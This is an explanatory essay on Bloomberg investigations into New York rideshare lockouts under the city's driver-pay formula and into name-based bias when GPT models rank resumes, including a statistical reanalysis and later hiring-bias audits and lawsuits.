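The drivers' recorded pay is still $27 an hour, because $24,300 divided by 900 hours is $27. But they were available for 1,000 hours, so they earned $24.30 per available hour. The required pay falls by 10 percent without any driver becoming busier.

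A driver who can't log in misses trips that day, and if passengers take as many rides as before, other drivers get the money. The lower pay rate takes effect at the next recalculation and applies to all drivers, including those the companies never locked out.

The TLC also averaged the rate across the whole industry, which gave each company a reason to blame the other. If Lyft's drivers sat idle, Uber had to pay its own drivers more. An Uber spokesperson said that the rule "bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures". Uber's complaint about the incentive was fair, but its market share was nearly triple Lyft's, so its own drivers counted for much more in the average. The two companies had a similar dispute over lockouts and city pay rules in 2019, which ended only with the pandemic.

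### Collecting the screenshots

The companies said lockouts were rare, according to *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, the team's entry for the Online News Association's Online Journalism Awards. Natalie Lung and Evan Gorelick, who had been interviewing protesting drivers, already had some screenshots of the message that appears during a lockout. Lung, Yin, Aaron Gordon and Denise Lu needed thousands of these screenshots for their investigation, which Bloomberg published on October 10, 2024. In GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts*, Yin describes how they got them.

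Drivers were already trading screenshots on WhatsApp, so Yin spent three days building a prototype tipline there. He and his colleagues drew on an open-source text-message bot that Dana Calacci, an MIT researcher, had written and used to study the pay of Target's gig workers. They also drew on an earlier project in which Gordon had collected receipts from ride-hailing drivers. They tested the tipline with a small group from the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union. Most drivers would be sitting in a car with little time, so the reporters let them answer a few questions by pressing buttons and did not ask for locations. Meta's moderation system froze the account because of the buttons and restored it a few days later without explanation. The reporters then promoted the tipline online and hung fliers in English and Spanish in a parking lot near JFK airport.

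Making it easy for drivers to take part left more work for the newsroom. Gordon led six reporters who identified the company and time in each screenshot, and discarded any that they could not date or that did not show a lockout. He and Yin then double-checked the labels.

Yin says nearly 900 drivers sent over 7,300 screenshots in about three weeks from mid-August. A summary of the October article on the blog *Once upon a time…* lists more than 5,300 screenshots, and the awards entry lists more than 800 drivers. Most likely, drivers sent 7,300 screenshots and 5,300 of them passed the checks. Neither figure is necessarily the number of separate lockouts, because a driver could send several screenshots of the same one.

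The drivers who took part were volunteers and made up about 1 percent of those registered in the city. Drivers who had suffered most from lockouts had the most reason to contribute, and some heard of the tipline through a union that was campaigning on the issue. The data therefore can't show what share of drivers the companies locked out or how many hours a typical driver lost. Even the busiest times in the data may partly reflect when drivers were free to take screenshots.

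But the main findings don't depend on a random sample. The team found lockouts at practically every hour of every day of the week, and a few genuine screenshots are enough to establish that for any given hour. Drivers who sent none could only have added more lockouts. Nor is a random sample needed to show that Uber locked out 81 drivers, on 109 occasions, during periods when it had guaranteed them access. This is good evidence against the claim that lockouts were rare.

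The evidence on surge pricing, the higher fares that apps charge when demand exceeds the supply of drivers, is more mixed. The team recorded prices at 83 fixed addresses every ten minutes through Obi, a service that compares fares, and matched them with the screenshots. More than 430 lockouts took place near a surge zone, which casts some doubt on Uber's explanation that it locked drivers out when demand was low. The surge price then rose in nearly half of those cases, but surge prices go up and down all the time, so the figure means little unless we know how often they rise when nobody is locked out.

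### What the lockouts were worth

The reporters estimated the effect on pay by applying hypothetical utilization rates to six months of trip data. A week after the investigation came out, Lung (2024), in *NYC Comptroller Urges New Rules to End Rideshare Lockouts*, put the companies' savings at "tens if not hundreds of millions in future driver pay". The range is wide because nobody knows what the utilization rate would have been without lockouts. Yin later said that each company withheld millions from drivers, which makes the loss sound more certain than Lung's reference to "future" pay does.

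Brad Lander, the city's comptroller, said in *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (New York City Comptroller, 2024) that the companies could cheat drivers of over $1 billion a year. Documented's *Comptroller Brad Lander Calls on TLC Commission to Release Ride Share Lockout* (2024) then attributed the $1 billion to Bloomberg and described it as money drivers had already lost. The union estimated the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 per driver a year (Brooklyn Eagle, 2024). If 900 drivers are 1 percent of the total, there are about 90,000 drivers, and the union's estimate comes to between $450 million and $720 million a year, well below Lander's figure.

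Neither company denied the lockouts or their effect on drivers. "We agree that lockouts are horrible," an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg, adding that the alternative was to remove drivers from the app altogether. Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else and wanted a long-term fix. The formula penalized companies for having too many drivers. Lander, who had sponsored the pay law, said its purpose was to make them manage how many they took on. Uber had tried this before it turned to lockouts, when it stopped signing up new drivers in April 2023, partly because of the rule.

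### What the city and the FTC did

Some of the official response came before the October investigation. Uber stopped its lockouts in early September under a deal with the city, and Lander asked the TLC for lockout data on September 30, as the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024) shows. But when he called for new rules on October 17, he cited Bloomberg. In December the TLC proposed replacing the changing pay calculation with a fixed one to remove the reason for lockouts.

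In June 2025 the commission voted unanimously for rules that took effect on August 1. Uber and Lyft must give drivers 72 hours' notice of a lockout, and they must wait at least 16 hours after a driver starts accepting trips before locking that driver out. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Drivers also got a 5 percent raise. The rules restrict lockouts without banning them and deal mainly with the unpredictability drivers had complained about. The union called the restrictions the "real victory" and the raise nominal, while Lyft maintained that the pay formula was still the underlying problem.

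Yin also lists among the investigation's effects an FTC inquiry, begun in January 2025, into whether Uber and Lyft had illegally coordinated to limit drivers' pay in the city. He writes that the FTC cited Bloomberg's work, which shows that officials there knew of it but not that it prompted them to act. The inquiry concerned an agreement from July 2024, three months before the October investigation. Bloomberg's June report is more likely to have been an early influence, since it made the lockouts public before the agreement existed. Yet it described the two companies blaming each other in emails to drivers, which hardly suggests coordination, and the October data showed how often lockouts happened, not whether the companies had planned them together. The reporting probably helped draw attention to the companies, but no greater influence is established. It is unclear whether the inquiry is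 still open, since Yin mentions no outcome and the FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential.

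## Testing how GPT ranks resumes by name

In March 2024 Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published a Bloomberg investigation of how OpenAI's GPT ranks equally qualified job applicants with different names. GPT is a large language model, an AI system trained on text to write replies to requests, and a small industry was already selling recruiting tools built on such models. The reporters spent five months on the test, according to *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* from the Online Journalism Awards, which honored it jointly with an earlier Bloomberg investigation of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The data was easier to collect than in the lockout investigation because OpenAI sells access to its models through an official API, but it was harder to interpret, and part of the published analysis is open to a serious statistical objection.

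### From employers to a language model

The experiment is a correspondence audit, a discrimination test that sends out matched applications differing only in a signal such as the applicant's name. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious resumes to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

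Because the researcher decides which name goes on which resume, qualifications cannot explain a difference in the results. But a name can also suggest an applicant's age or social class, so a correspondence audit measures the response to names, which can reflect more than race.

Chi Hack Night's *Auditing OpenAI's GPT for hiring bias* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Yin, describes the Bloomberg experiment as reproducing "a classic hiring discrimination study". The main change is that GPT replaces the employer. GPT also compares eight applicants at once, whereas an employer in the older studies either called an applicant back or didn't.

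### Eight resumes, 1,000 times

The reporters first compiled 800 names, 100 for each gender in four groups (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian). Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), the public collection of the project's code and data, lists North Carolina voter records and the US census as the sources. North Carolina records voters' race, so the reporters could pick out names much more common in one group than in the others.

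They chose real postings from Fortune 500 companies for four jobs: financial analyst, software engineer, human resources (HR) specialist and retail manager. For each job they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical resumes, then edited them so that every applicant had the same educational background, years of experience and last job title. In each trial they drew one name from each of the eight groups, assigned the names to the resumes at random, shuffled the resumes and asked GPT to rank them. The random assignment kept any small advantage of one resume from always going to the same group, and the shuffling did the same if the model tended to prefer resumes in a certain position, such as the first one it reads.

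They ran 1,000 trials for each job with GPT-3.5, the most widely used version at the time, and again with GPT-4, for about 8,000 rankings in all. If the names had no effect, each group would rank first in about 12.5 percent of trials.

### Results by job

For the financial analyst job, GPT ranked Black applicants' names first least often. It ranked Asian women's names first more than twice as often as Black men's. For the software engineering job, it ranked Black women's names first only 11 percent of the time, 36 percent less often than the top-ranked group's. For the HR job, by contrast, it ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. Bloomberg reported that GPT seldom ranked men's names first for the retail job.

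The direction of the bias varied by job. Resumes with women's names ranked well for the HR job, a field in which most workers are women, and those with Black women's names ranked poorly for the engineering job. This is consistent with the model reproducing stereotypes about who does which work. But the reporters used one posting per job, and a second HR posting might have produced a different ranking.

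The reporters also ran the names through ADA-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar get similar numbers. The reporters then used a program called UMAP to reduce each list to two numbers, so they could plot every name on a flat map. If names from one group were close together on the map, that would mean the model had learned to associate those names with the group. That would make biased ranking possible but wouldn't show that it happened, and ADA-002 is a different model from the two that ranked the resumes.

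OpenAI responded that results from its models "out of the box" may not reflect what its customers get, since customers often adjust the models for their own products, DiBenedetto reported in *AI shows clear racial bias when used for job recruiting*. This limits what the test can show, and the reporters themselves called it a simplified version of a typical HR workflow, in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). But OpenAI's response is not evidence that customers' adjustments remove the disparities.

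### The four-fifths rule

In the same passage, Bloomberg wrote that GPT-3.5's preferences "would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination". The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. A rate below that suggests adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whatever the intent.

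If only first place counts as being selected, Black women's selection rate for the software job was 11 percent. That is 36 percent less than the rate for the group ranked first most often, which must have been about 17.2 percent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.64, well under 0.8. The ratio could be quite different for an employer who interviewed the top four of the eight, because selection rates would then average 50 percent.

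The more serious problem is that a perfectly fair ranker can fail the test by chance. If a ranker picked one of eight groups at random 1,000 times, the most-picked group would typically come first about 141 times and the least-picked about 109 times, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the test. About 65 percent of such runs would fail, because the test compares the two most extreme of eight groups and each group comes first only about 125 times on average.

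Bloomberg reported bias for every combination of job and model except retail managers ranked by GPT-4. If its criterion was the four-fifths rule alone, seven of the eight combinations failed. A fair ranker would average about five failures, and would have seven or more about one time in six. The number of failures is therefore very weak evidence of bias. The size of a failure can be much stronger evidence, since a fair ranker produces a ratio as low as 0.64 in only about 1 percent of runs.

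To guard against this, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, looks for both a ratio under 0.8 and a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to put down to chance (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026).

### Lerner's reanalysis

Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, which runs practice interviews for software engineers, noticed that Bloomberg's article reported no significance tests. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, she ran them on Bloomberg's published counts. She used a chi-squared test, which squares each group's difference from the expected 125, divides it by 125 and adds up the results. A larger total gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability that a ranker with no preferences would produce a total at least that large. By convention, a p-value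 under 0.05 is significant.

| Job | p-value, GPT-3.5 | p-value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

By her count, GPT-3.5's rankings differed significantly in two of the four jobs, and GPT-4's in none. Bloomberg should have reported such tests. It had less basis for its statements about GPT-4 than about GPT-3.5.

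However, Lerner's p-value of 0.4736 for GPT-3.5 and software engineers does not fit the percentages Bloomberg published. The best-placed group came first about 172 times, which alone adds 17.7 to the total (47 squared, divided by 125). Black women's 110 first places add 1.8. The other six groups share the remaining 718 and add at least 1.4, even if they split them evenly. The total is therefore at least 20.8, for a p-value of about 0.004. Even if rounding exaggerated the gap as much as possible, the p-value would be under 0.04. A p-value of 0.4736 requires a total of only about 6.6. Swapping the two models would not explain the mismatch, because Lerner's GPT-4 figure, which she gives as 0.2442 in her text and 0.1658 in her table, is also too high. Either Bloomberg's percentages or Lerner's p-values are wrong. If the percentages are right, GPT-3.5's rankings differed significantly between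 groups in three jobs.

The analyst result holds up on either account. When one group comes first more than twice as often as another in 1,000 rankings, the p-value is under 0.001, regardless of how the other six groups did. Bloomberg's claim that GPT-3.5 "seldom" put men first for the retail job is less certain, because if Lerner's p-value for that job is right, men came first at least 45 percent of the time.

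Lerner also concludes more than her table supports. She writes that there was "no evidence of racial bias" in the data, although she found highly significant differences in two jobs. Her test doesn't separate race from gender, so the HR result could come mostly from a preference for women's names. For GPT-4, a lack of significance means only that 1,000 rankings were too few to distinguish any preference from chance, as Lerner accepts in a footnote.

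In the same footnote, she argues that GPT was less biased than human recruiters. She finds a drop of 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates in Bloomberg's data, compared with 2.1 points in a recent large study of employers by Kline, Rose and Walters. But GPT did slightly worse in relative terms. Its drop of 1.5 points from an expected 12.5 percent is a 12 percent reduction, while 2.1 points would be a reduction of about 9 percent in the employer study, where 23 to 25 percent of applicants were called back.

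Lerner thinks the bigger problem is that GPT is bad at judging resumes. She had GPT-4 score several thousand LinkedIn profiles of engineers whose interview results her company knew. The scores separated engineers with a 45 percent chance of passing from those with a 50 percent chance, which is barely useful. Her company offers employers an alternative to resumes, so she has an interest in that finding, but it is a good reason to be cautious about judging resumes with GPT, whether or not GPT is biased by name.

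She wrote that she had asked Bloomberg for clarification before publishing and would retract her criticism if she had missed something. Neither Yin nor Bloomberg appears to have replied publicly.

### Newer models and other tests

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a much larger correspondence audit in 2026, with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in name, one Black-sounding and one White-sounding, and matched them to 6,006 real entry-level postings. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The researchers also ran a similar test with men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

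| Model and release date | Share of "yes" answers | White names' advantage, in points | Men's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
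| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored White names. The 13 later models showed no significant gap or one in favor of Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models toward neutrality. They also point out that favoring Black applicants is still unequal treatment.

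Their GPT-3.5 test also found a bias, but a much smaller one than Bloomberg found. GPT-3.5 approved roughly 92 percent of applicants with White names and 90 percent of those with Black names. The ratio of about 0.98 easily passes the four-fifths rule, while Bloomberg's software ranking had a ratio of 0.64. Both results can be accurate. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94 percent of the pairs, because a name matters only when the decision is close. Every decision was close in Bloomberg's test because the resumes were nearly identical, so even a slight preference for a name could decide who came first. This makes ranking a sensitive way to detect a bias, but it probably exaggerates how much names matter when applicants really differ. The yes-or-no test probably understates the effect of names, at least for a model that approves nine applicants in ten, because small preferences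 matter more when a recruiter with one vacancy has to compare candidates.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the test's design. An and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo score about 361,000 resumes with randomized identities. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, about 35 percent of applicants reached a cutoff of 80 points out of 100, and the model's biases raised Black women's chances of reaching it by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, while lowering Black men's by 1.4. GPT-3.5 favored women in that test, but Gao and colleagues found that it favored men. Bloomberg found that it favored women for some jobs and men for others.

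This weakens the claim of a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the comparison, GPT-4 is absent, and GPT-3.5 might have shown a different bias with different questions. The finding on newer models does have independent support. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a study in which the models rated women and people of color above White men. The study's researchers also found adverse impact ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions, much the same problem as in Bloomberg's test.

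Some of the later evidence points toward neutrality or overcorrection, and some toward discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan tested three language models that pick resumes by how closely they match a job description, as a search engine picks documents. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes clear discrimination by gender and race across nine occupations. Because the findings differ, a company that wants to know whether its own tool is biased has to test that tool with the task and instructions it actually uses.

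### Hiring tools in use

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring tool in use. Its vendor, pymetrics, gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022 and had no right to veto the research. The software assesses applicants through online games rather than resumes. The games are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model trained on how current employees played them either recommends an applicant or does not.

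Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers also examined each position separately, as US guidelines require. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 17.6 percent showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Some positions would fail by chance when so many are tested, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 10.6 percent. These positions drew many applications, including about a quarter of all those from Black applicants. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

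A correspondence audit would have missed this because the pymetrics models score gameplay, so changing a name would have no effect. But the study cannot show that the applicants the software turned down were as suitable as those it recommended. This matters because an employer can legally defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job. Bloomberg's experiment removes that defense by making the applicants equal, but it did not measure real hiring decisions.

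US courts are now considering whether companies that sell hiring software are liable for such disparities. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed mostly on adverse impact, also called disparate impact, as Dorrian reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says the allegations are false and its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July Lin refused the company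 an immediate appeal on the age claims. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Bloomberg did not test Workday's software, so its results are not evidence about Workday. But a ruling in the case shows why outside tests are useful. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled on June 1, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over.

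The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the plan was at the White House for review. Applicants could still sue over adverse impact, because the civil rights laws behind the guidelines would remain, but employers and auditors would have less official guidance on how to measure it.
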